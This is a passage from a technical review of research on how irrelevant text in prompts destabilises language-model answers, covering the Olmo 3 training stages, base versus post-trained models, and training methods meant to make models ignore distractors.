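Picking the best of several lengths on the same questions tends to produce a gain even if the tokens do nothing. The baseline also varies between tables in the paper. Llama's accuracy without added tokens is 35.4% in this comparison but 41.8% and 43.0% in two others, and these differences are larger than the gain from slashes. The losses from question marks are harder to dismiss, because they remained even at the most favorable length tested.

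The position of the tokens mattered more than the choice of symbol. One model's score rose from 72.4% to 75.0% when they came just before the question, but fell to 69.6% when they came before the system message and to 51.2% when they came at a random point. When they came at the end, the model scored zero because it only repeated them.

To test the mechanism, Shi, Wan and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and altered the activations directly. Their method, ARM, selects activations near zero in the first layer and moves them away from zero by random amounts. On MATH-500, Llama scored 43.0% normally, 44.9% with meaningless tokens and 45.8% with ARM. Such a change in activations can therefore accompany a higher score without any added text. The result is weaker evidence that meaningless tokens such as slashes work the same way, because the researchers tuned ARM separately for each model and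 benchmark and did not report whether both methods changed the same answers.

The account is also hard to extend to long pseudo-word texts. Shi, Wan and colleagues inserted up to 70 tokens and found that accuracy dropped sharply when there were too many, but in Zhang and colleagues' test, 10,000 tokens barely changed most models' average accuracy. Varied text may also act differently from repeated symbols. Repeating the word "he" 55 times improved accuracy, while random sentences reduced it, which Shi, Wan and colleagues attribute to the more varied signals in sentences. Attention to the added tokens is also not the only way they can affect an answer, because filler lowered accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiments even when it was masked.

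### What could cause gains as well as losses?

Meaningless text can change answers from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The explanation that fits this pattern best is that the text shifts the model's internal activations, and when two answers are almost equally likely, a small shift can favor either one. The same text produces different activations in different models, which would explain why their answers change on different questions. But this explanation would fit almost any pattern of changes, so the fit is not strong evidence.

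The changes in answers do not seem to be pure chance. If each of Zhang and colleagues' ten pseudo-word texts shifted answers in its own random direction, averaging over the texts would remove about two-thirds of the effect. The large changes that remain after averaging suggest that the texts have something in common that shifts answers, such as their length or the presence of an extra message.

A general preference for one answer, such as the shift away from "yes" that Wang and colleagues found in image models, could also make some answers right and others wrong. That shift was usually larger when the prompt presented the same text as possibly related to the image. A preference for one option letter could have a similar effect on multiple-choice tests, but it cannot explain the changes on SimpleQA Verified, which has no options.

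Copying from the added text can also raise or lower accuracy, but it can raise it only if the text sometimes contains or suggests the right answer. Stopping reasoning early mainly explains drops in accuracy, and it cannot explain changes in models that answer with reasoning switched off. Attention to distractors matters for text with usable content, which pseudo-words lack.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

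An open model would allow a direct test, because researchers can change its internals and read the probability of each answer without sampling. They would first record how pseudo-words change each answer, then repeat the questions with three interventions:

- **Switch off the heads that copy from context.** If copying causes the changes, most of them should disappear.
- **Transfer the activations.** Researchers would record how pseudo-words alter the activations for a question, then make the same alteration without the pseudo-words. If activation shifts are the cause, the same answers should change in the same direction.
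- **Add a random push of the same size.** If narrow leads are all that matters, random pushes should disturb much the same questions as the pseudo-words do. If they disturb different ones, the particular push from the text matters as well.

The heads would have to be identified again, because those in *Llama See, Llama Do* were found using short factual statements and may not be the ones that respond to pseudo-words. Shi, Wan and colleagues concentrated their analysis on the first layer, but the transfer would also have to cover later layers, which could amplify or cancel the initial change.

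## At which stage of training does instability arise?

Instability first appears during pretraining and grows during post-training, at least in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues followed through all its stages. It is less clear how much of the later growth is a new weakness, because post-training can also make a model more confident, and a confident model's probabilities move further when its preferred answer changes.

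### One model from pretraining to release

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Most developers don't release their checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI published the checkpoints and training data of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what each stage trains on. The table combines that description with the changes in INS and WTD that Zhang and colleagues found on 500 MMLU questions.

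| Stage | Training material for the 7B Instruct model | MMLU score | Effect on INS and WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic PDFs and code | 62.3% | Both emerge gradually |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, with much more math, code and question-and-answer text | 66.9% | Both jump, then settle at lower values |
| Context extension | 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents | 66.9% | None singled out |
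| SFT | Reasoning traces, then direct replies to about 2.2 million prompts | 67.1% | Both rise substantially |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse replies to about 260,000 prompts | 69.1% | Both rise again |
| Reinforcement learning | Chat, math and code tasks with rewards | 69.1% | None singled out |

The MMLU scores come from Ettinger and colleagues. The first three are from a different test suite than the last three, so the increase from 66.9% to 67.1% only roughly indicates the effect of SFT. The small increase is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' observation that SFT changed performance only modestly while making the model much less stable.

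Zhang and colleagues suggest that the jump in instability at the start of midtraining may come from the sudden change in training data, but they did not test this, for example by introducing the new data gradually. Web pages and PDFs make up only about a third of the midtraining data. The rest is about 39% math and code, 14% question-and-answer text, 8% reasoning traces and 6% instructions with responses. Whatever the cause, a checkpoint from early in midtraining would look less robust than one from the end.

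Context extension enlarged the model's window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The irrelevant text in this test was only 1,000 tokens long, which already fit in the original window, so the test doesn't measure whether context extension helps with long irrelevant texts. This stage probably gave the model little practice at ignoring them, because Ettinger and colleagues let each token attend only to its own document to keep neighboring documents from distracting the model.

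The SFT step covers two rounds of training because Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model from the SFT version of their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The Instruct model therefore learned first from long reasoning traces and then from direct replies. Comparing the model before and after SFT cannot show which round made it less stable.

In DPO, many of the preferred replies came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one. The data also included 5,000 prompts with an invented chat history, whose earlier turns were either paraphrases of the final question or related questions that did not depend on it. These histories resemble the irrelevant chat turns in other experiments, but the prompts made up only about 2% of the data, and instability after pseudo-words still rose.

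### A different test from the main experiment

Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option letter directly after 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words, using the same method as in their other tests of open models. They began the model's reply with "Correct Answer:", so it could not reason before answering. This method has no sampling noise, so they did not subtract a noise floor.

The scores are therefore not comparable with those of the eight models in the main experiment. The post-trained gemma-4-12B-it has a WTD of 40.7 points here and Mistral-Large-3 has 47.3 on MMLU-Pro, but Mistral received ten times as much text, answered harder questions and could explain its answers. Mistral's WTD before noise correction was also higher, at 56.5.

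"Average performance" has a different meaning in this test too. It is the average probability the model gives the correct letter, not the share of questions it gets right. A model that always gave the correct option 45% and split the rest equally among the other three would choose correctly every time, but its average would be 45%.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Zhang and colleagues also compared two base models from other developers with their post-trained versions. The figures in every column except the first are in percentage points.

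| Model | Average probability of correct option | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 72.5% | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.8% | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B | 58.5% | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B-it | 78.5% | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

INS and WTD are higher after post-training in both model families, so the increase is not specific to Olmo. These comparisons are of post-training as a whole, so they cannot separate the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

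Together, INS and the average change imply that Qwen's average loss grew from about 2.4 to 5.4 points while its average gain shrank from about 1.4 to 0.9, so the added text became more harmful overall. In Gemma, losses and gains both grew but almost cancelled out, which kept the average change close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. In the main experiment, the intervals for uncorrected WTD on 500 MMLU-Pro questions were about 11 to 20 points wide. Part of that width came from random sampling of answers, which does not affect the scores here. The choice of questions still affects them, and WTD depends on only 50 of the questions. Gemma's rise of 16.2 points is therefore more reliable than Qwen's rise of 7.6.

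### New weakness or greater confidence?

INS and WTD can rise without any change in how the added text affects a model's preferences. Suppose a question has two plausible options, and post-training multiplies the log odds between them by five but changes nothing else. The table shows the probability of the correct option without and with the added text.

| Question | Before post-training | After post-training |
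|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | 60% → 40% | 88% → 12% |
| Clear lead | 88% → 77% | Over 99.9% → 99.8% |

On the question with the narrow lead, the text reverses the model's preference both before and after post-training, but post-training increases the measured loss from 20 points to 76. On the question with the clear lead, the loss almost disappears after post-training. Greater confidence therefore concentrates the losses in fewer questions, which can raise WTD steeply.

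There is some evidence that post-training has this effect in Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues found that their Think model had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, meaning it concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. They did not report the same measurement for the Instruct model, which had its own DPO data.

Gemma's losses fit this explanation. The worst-affected tenth of questions accounted for about two-thirds of the base model's total loss and about 96% of the post-trained model's. The average probability of the correct option also rose by 20 points with post-training, which could reflect greater confidence as well as more knowledge.

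But greater confidence cannot fully explain the Gemma result. If post-training only scaled up the log odds, the text would shift each question's log odds in the same direction in both versions, and the shifts should be positively correlated. The correlation was 0.01, and the test had no sampling noise that could have lowered it. Post-training evidently changed which questions the text affects, even if it did not make the model more sensitive overall.

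Qwen's results fit the confidence explanation less well. The average probability it gave the correct option rose by only 1.3 points, and the share of the total loss from the worst tenth of questions fell from about 58% to 39%. The losses were spread over more questions, which looks more like a real increase in sensitivity.

The scoring method may also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues say they recorded the probability of the correct letter, but they don't mention rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. If pseudo-words made the post-trained Qwen more likely to start its answer with something other than a letter, such as a formatting mark, the correct letter would lose probability on many questions even if the model still ranked the same option highest.

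The prompt format may account for part of the rise after SFT. Post-trained models received the question in their own chat format, while base checkpoints without one received plain text with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". The Olmo checkpoints before SFT probably received plain text too, because Ettinger and colleagues had kept chat markers out of the midtraining data. They did this after a trial in which the model began to produce the markers in its answers and its measured GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. If the earlier Olmo checkpoints did receive plain text, the prompt format also changed at SFT. The format cannot explain the further rise after DPO, because the model already had its chat format by then.

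Several controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **Count how often the most probable option changes.** Stretching the log odds does not affect which option is in the lead. If post-training raised INS but not the number of changed answers, greater confidence would be the likely cause.
- **Compare questions that start from the same probability.** A question at 95% in the base model and 95% in the post-trained model has the same room to fall in both.
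- **Use one prompt format throughout.** If a post-trained model is much steadier with the plain-text labels, the chat format is part of the cause.

Zhang and colleagues do not report these controls for the open models. Their finding that instability rises with post-training therefore describes how the probabilities change but does not establish the cause.

### Which questions change

The correlations between Olmo checkpoints changed most during midtraining and SFT. Irrelevant text may lower accuracy on a question at one stage but have no effect, or even raise accuracy, at the next. SFT uses far less data than pretraining, so a small amount of training can largely determine which questions irrelevant text affects.

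A developer would therefore have to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning, because results from the earlier version may not show where the new losses occur.

### Does the training data matter?

While designing the midtraining stage, Ettinger and colleagues tried data mixtures weighted toward certain kinds of material. One had more web pages, question-and-answer text and instructions, and no math, code or reasoning traces. Another had more math, code and reasoning traces, some web pages, and no question-and-answer text or instructions. The final mixture included all of these.

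Zhang and colleagues tested three checkpoints that branched from the same model about a third of the way through pretraining and were then trained on different data mixtures.

| Checkpoint | Average probability of correct option | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before midtraining | 25.4% | −2.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| Question-and-answer mixture | 44.9% | −1.6 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Math, code and reasoning mixture | 43.1% | −1.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
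| Final mixture | 47.4% | −2.1 | 6.9 | 22.1 |

Training on the math, code and reasoning mixture made the model much better at the questions, while its INS hardly changed and its WTD fell slightly. Performance can therefore improve without greater instability. The final mixture gave the best performance and the highest instability, even though it was the most balanced of the three.

The two mixtures with higher INS both contained question-and-answer text and instructions. Some of this material was multiple-choice, including questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from Reddit discussions. The multiple-choice material may have taught the model to choose an answer letter with more confidence, which alone would raise INS. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by removing only the multiple-choice questions from a mixture.

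Zhang and colleagues call the comparison observational. The shared starting point makes it stronger than a comparison between unrelated models, but several ingredients changed at once. Each mixture also has only one checkpoint, so the table cannot show how much the scores would vary between repeated runs of the same training. The gap of 0.4 points in INS between the question-and-answer mixture and the final one could easily be due to chance.

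The lowest INS alone would also not be a good reason to choose a mixture. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the final mixture scored 77.4 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology and 57.3 on math. The mixture weighted towards math and code scored 69.6 on those multiple-choice questions. The question-and-answer mixture scored 78.1 on them but only 27.5 on math.

The checkpoint before midtraining scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it showed almost no measurable ability on the test and its score had little room to fall. Some of the rise in WTD during pretraining may occur because higher scores have more room to fall.

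Yet the same checkpoint had an INS of 5.0, probably because it favored certain letters regardless of the question, and the pseudo-words changed which ones. If the probability of A fell from 40% to 22% on every question, the correct answer would lose 18 percentage points wherever it was A, even with no loss of knowledge. Shuffling the options would test this explanation. If it is right, the losses would occur on the questions where A is the correct answer after shuffling.

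### Reasoning models at three stages

*Reasoning Shift* uses MATH-500 to test the Think model, which can reason before it answers, at three stages of training: after SFT, after DPO and in its final form. It also tests the final Instruct model. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. For the Instruct model, which has no separate reasoning stage, the number in brackets is the response length.

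| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After a chat turn | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 94.5% (2,671) | 91.4% (1,908) | 89.1% (1,611) | 90.2% (1,829) |
| Think, after DPO | 93.5% (3,051) | 91.0% (2,437) | 88.7% (2,395) | 89.7% (2,286) |
| Think, final | 95.2% (3,664) | 93.2% (2,859) | 92.2% (2,788) | 92.1% (2,851) |
| Instruct, final | 91.2% (925) | 89.8% (1,162) | 90.5% (1,089) | 89.1% (1,139) |

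When the prompt included Shakespeare, all three Think checkpoints used 20% to 29% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 2.0 to 3.1 points of accuracy. They lost more after a chat turn, from 3.0 to 5.4 points.

In all three settings, the loss was largest after SFT and smallest in the final model. This seems to conflict with the rise in INS and WTD that Zhang and colleagues found after DPO. However, the differences between checkpoints are small for a test of 500 problems, and they are in average accuracy, not INS or WTD. The Think models could work through each problem, while the Instruct checkpoints in the MMLU test had to name an option immediately.

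The final Instruct model's responses became 26% longer after Shakespeare text, although its accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Other models without a reasoning stage do not all write longer responses. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-4.1's average response grew from 304 to 326 tokens when Zhang and colleagues added pseudo-words, but Qwen3.5-27B wrote less after Shakespeare text even with its reasoning mode off.

After SFT, the Think model already reasoned less when given irrelevant text, so the later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, did not create the tendency. SFT may have created it, but so may midtraining, which included reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If those models also reason less after irrelevant text, SFT is not necessary for the effect.

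## Can models be trained to ignore irrelevant context?

Training can make a model much better at ignoring irrelevant text, but the clearest success comes from one small model solving artificial problems that closely resemble its training examples. In other cases the gains are smaller, and they may come partly from the model improving overall, because accuracy also rose when no irrelevant text was added.

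The idea of training models to ignore irrelevant context predates current reasoning models. *The Intrusion Pathway* cites earlier attempts to train models on noisy text or to manage what enters the prompt, including work by Yoran and colleagues (2024) on systems that retrieve documents.

### Training with Shakespeare in the prompt

When a maximum-effort prompt failed to stop Shakespeare's plays from shortening models' reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues tried SFT. They started from the version of Olmo-3-7B-Think that had completed SFT but not the later stages, and trained it again on a tenth of its original SFT data. For each example, they chose one of four options at random:

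- leave it unchanged
- put a long passage of Shakespeare in front
- put one unrelated exchange between a user and an assistant in front
- put several unrelated exchanges in front

About three-quarters of the examples therefore contained up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The target response stayed the same, so the training taught the model to reason as if the text were not there. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

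| Added text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% (2,671) | 96.1% (2,869) |
| 16,000 tokens of chat | 92.2% (1,781) | 94.5% (2,674) |
| 32,000 tokens of chat | 89.1% (1,611) | 89.8% (2,606) |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4% (1,908) | 93.8% (2,806) |

The training almost restored the length of the reasoning. With Shakespeare in the prompt, traces were 98% as long as without it, up from 71% before training. But the accuracy loss shrank only from 3.1 points to 2.3, and with 32,000 tokens of chat it grew from 5.4 to 6.3. On a test of 500 problems, each change amounts to four or five problems, so the training may not have reduced the accuracy loss at all.

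The model also improved on questions without added text, by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and from 49.2% to 54.2% on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. More training on the same examples without irrelevant text might have helped just as much, but Rodionov and colleagues report no such control. They also used Shakespeare in both training and testing, so the result does not show whether the longer reasoning would carry over to other text, such as web pages or computer logs.

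### Rewarding a model for finding useful information

*Lost in the Noise* compares SFT with two kinds of reinforcement learning. All three methods train on NoisyInstruct, which the researchers built from the data NVIDIA used to post-train its Nemotron Nano 2 model. Some examples contain only a question and its answer. Others add a distractor, a hint or both. A hint gives background, such as a definition or a method, but not the answer.

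In the simpler kind of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. The other kind adds what the researchers call a rationale-aware reward:

1. The prompt contains a question, a hint and usually a distractor.
2. The model writes three responses. In each one, it can copy or paraphrase useful information between two markers.
3. A second language model compares the marked passage with the reference information and awards a point if they match.
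4. The response also earns the usual reward for a correct answer.
5. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes responses that scored above their group's average more likely.

The table shows how the extra reward could change what the model learns, if the two rewards counted equally.

| Response | Final answer | Marked passage | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
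| A | Right | From the hint | 1 | 2 |
| B | Right | From the distractor | 1 | 1 |
| C | Wrong | From the hint | 0 | 1 |

With the answer reward alone, the average is 0.67, so training makes both A and B more likely, even though B relied on the wrong text. With both rewards, the average is 1.33 and only A is above it, so training makes only A more likely. The extra reward also helps when all three answers are wrong. The model can't learn from the answer reward then, because it is zero for every response, but the extra reward can still be higher for a response that found the hint.

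Du and colleagues prompted a model to recite the evidence before answering, and this method trains a similar behavior.

### What the three methods changed

The researchers trained three reasoning models and tested them on NoisyBench. The next table shows how many points each model's ordinary average over the eleven datasets changed, calculated from the paper's individual scores. The last column shows the average changes the paper reports for questions without added text.

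| Model and training | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| SFT | −14.7 | −17.1 | −9.2 | Not reported |
| Answer reward | +1.1 | +2.0 | +6.4 | Not reported |
| Both rewards | +4.4 | +4.5 | +8.5 | +0.6 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | | | | |
| SFT | +5.1 | −11.2 | +7.9 | Not reported |
| Answer reward | +6.5 | −2.0 | +12.9 | Not reported |
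| Both rewards | +9.1 | +1.7 | +15.7 | +1.4 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | | | | |
| SFT | −14.7 | −14.6 | −16.6 | Not reported |
| Answer reward | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Not reported |
| Both rewards | +2.0 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +1.0 |

Training with both rewards had the best result in every comparison. In most cases, the two smaller models gained much more with added text than without it, which suggests that they learned something specific to noisy prompts. This is less clear for the largest model, which gained about 2 points with added text and 1 point without it.

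If the extra reward works by teaching models to find useful passages, it should help most on the three datasets that require searching through documents. Qwen3-4B scored higher with both rewards than with the answer reward alone in eight of the nine combinations of document dataset and added text. On the AIME25 mathematics problems, which have no documents to search, it scored slightly lower with both rewards for two of the three kinds of added text. But the distilled model scored higher in only three of the nine document comparisons, so the pattern is not consistent.

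All three models improved most when the context contained hard negatives. These had also hurt performance most on average before training, so there was more to recover. Another possible reason is that the researchers generated the hard negatives for training in the same way as many of those in the test, so a model could learn to recognize their style without getting better at ignoring misleading text in general. The researchers checked that the two sets differed in meaning, but this check would not detect a shared style.

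### Why SFT helped in one study and hurt in another

SFT lowered the ordinary average in seven of nine comparisons and the harmonic mean, which the paper uses, in eight. For the distilled model with random documents, the harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9, although the ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3. A drop from 1.7 to 1.1 on the TauBench shop tasks outweighed the gains elsewhere in the harmonic mean.

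The researchers attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities a model already had. Several differences from the Shakespeare experiment fit this explanation.

| | *Reasoning Shift* | *Lost in the Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A reasoning model partway through post-training | Three released reasoning models |
| Training examples | The model's own earlier SFT data | Data for another developer's model |
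| Target response | The original response | An answer and the useful reference |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Maximum length of an example | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A rate ten times as high, applied to unfamiliar examples, is more likely to disrupt what the model can already do. Rodionov and colleagues chose a low rate to limit this risk. The target responses may also matter, because if those in NoisyInstruct contained little reasoning, SFT would have taught the models to reason less.

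Length may also have contributed, since most distractors in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000 tokens, which is over the maximum for an SFT example. But length can't be the whole reason, because reinforcement learning used even shorter prompts (up to 4,096 tokens) and still raised most scores.

Scores without added text would help settle the question. If SFT lowered those scores as much as it lowered the scores with distractors, it damaged the models generally, and its results are weak evidence about whether models can learn to ignore distractors. The paper reports scores without added text only for models trained with both rewards.

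### A reported gain that does not match its scores

The January 2026 version of *Lost in the Noise* reports that the two rewards together raised Qwen3-4B's average score with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5, a gain of 55.4%. The averages for the untrained model (35.7) and for the answer reward alone (38.1) are correct harmonic means. However, the eleven scores listed beside the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, which would be a gain of about 25%. Their arithmetic mean is 51.0, so using the wrong kind of average does not explain the 55.5.

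With the corrected figure, adding the extra reward improves the average by about 6.5 points over the answer reward alone, instead of 17.4. Most of that gain comes from one dataset, BBEH-Mini, where the model scored 33.4 with both rewards and 15.9 with the answer reward alone. If it had scored 15.9 in both cases, the averages would be 39.4 with both rewards and 38.1 with the answer reward alone. The 33.4 is also unusually high, since the same trained model scored only about 22 on BBEH-Mini when the distractors were chats or hard negatives.

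The starting score is also uncertain. The paper identifies the trained model as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which scores 45.2 with random documents in the main results before training, slightly more than the 44.7 it reaches after training. The training table lists the model as "Qwen3-4B" with a starting score of 35.7, and its AIME25 score is 18.7 instead of the 60.0 in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference. Comparisons within the training table may still be fair, but they do not show that the method improves on the untrained model's best result.

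The paper's largest percentage gain is 306.5%, for the distilled model with hard negatives. This figure matches the listed scores, but its size again depends on using the harmonic mean, which rose from 6.3 to 25.6. The ordinary average rose by 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4.

### Training with strong distractors

Software generates every GSM-DC problem, so Yang and colleagues could control the distractors in training as precisely as those in their test. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems with 2 to 15 reasoning steps. They trained one version of the model without distractors, one each with light, medium and hard distraction, and one with a mixture. Problems at the hard level have many more irrelevant quantities, often linked to one another.

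All five versions were then tested on new problems, some of the same lengths and some longer (16 to 22 steps). The table shows step accuracy, which requires every equation to be correct.

| Distractors in training | With distractors, 2–15 steps | With distractors, 16–22 steps | Without, 2–15 steps | Without, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Light | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
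| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Training with hard distractors raised accuracy from 35.9% to 78.0% on 2-to-15-step problems that contained distractors, while accuracy on problems without distractors hardly changed. A generally better model would have improved on both, so this is the strongest evidence in the three studies that training can teach a model to ignore irrelevant text.

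On longer problems, the gain was 5.4 points with distractors and 2.8 without, so about half of the gain with distractors may reflect better general problem-solving. Even the best version failed on more than four-fifths of these problems.

Training with light or medium distractors made the model perform worse on longer problems than training with none. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficult distractors matter more than varied ones, but they do not explain why weak ones did harm. Problems with difficult distractors also contain more text, so the model trained on them had more practice with long inputs.

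The longer problems test whether the training extends to more steps, but they don't test new kinds of distractor, because the same templates about shops and campuses produced all the training and test problems. Yang and colleagues also trained only a one-billion-parameter model, and a much larger model may learn different behavior.

They also trained a separate model to score partial solutions, using examples to which they had added irrelevant quantities and arithmetic errors. During testing, Llama generated several options for each next step, and the search continued from those with the best scores. This raised the hard-trained version's accuracy on longer problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%, but each answer took more computation.

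### Instructions that the model should not follow

Two other methods from 2026 deal with irrelevant instructions, which a model may try to carry out. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) divides the prompt into labelled blocks, one of which names the instruction to follow and the data to use. The training examples add one to three other instructions and up to three pieces of unrelated data without changing the correct output. A model that relies on the position or wording of an instruction will make mistakes, and training penalizes them. The prompt states which text matters, whereas in NoisyBench and GSM-DC the model has to work that out.

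*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found that models already assign a higher probability to the right response than to one that follows a distracting instruction. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text's tokens higher probability on average. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 examples to test whether training could strengthen this preference.

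### Blocking a few attention heads instead

*The Intrusion Pathway* describes an alternative that needs no training. The researchers looked for attention heads that attend to irrelevant text and, when that text is present, contribute less to the correct answer. They stopped about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of a model's total, from attending to the text before the question. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy that models had lost to distractors on four tasks, and the models kept most of the benefit of helpful text.

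The researchers chose the heads using factual questions and kept the same set for the other tasks. A developer would still need access to the model's internals, and the software would have to identify where the added text ends and the question begins.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt with its state from a run without the distractors, which recovered 97.6% of the loss. This gives an idea of how much can be recovered, but it is not a practical remedy, because anyone who can run the question without the distractors can use that answer.

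### Do trained models change fewer answers?

Rodionov and colleagues, *Lost in the Noise* and Yang and colleagues report their training results as averages, not as the INS or WTD scores that Zhang and colleagues use. A smaller loss of accuracy after training does not guarantee that fewer answers change, because the added text may spoil as many correct answers as before but correct more wrong ones.

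Average accuracies do set limits on uncorrected INS. It is at least the change in average accuracy. It is at most the sum of the error rates with and without the text, because an answer that changes between right and wrong must be wrong in one of the two conditions.

For Olmo with Shakespeare, these limits put INS between 3.1 and 14.1 points before training and between 2.3 and 10.1 points after it. The ranges overlap, so instability could have fallen or risen.

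In GSM-DC, training with hard distractors made the model's solutions more stable on problems with 2 to 15 steps, provided that the problems with and without distractors match. On these problems, the version trained without distractors must have an INS of at least 46 points, and the version trained with hard distractors can have at most 40. On longer problems, the two versions' possible INS ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the training helped.

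The worst losses could still be severe. The hard-trained version fails on 22% of the shorter problems when they contain distractors. If it always solves at least half of those failed problems when the distractors are removed, its WTD is 100 points.
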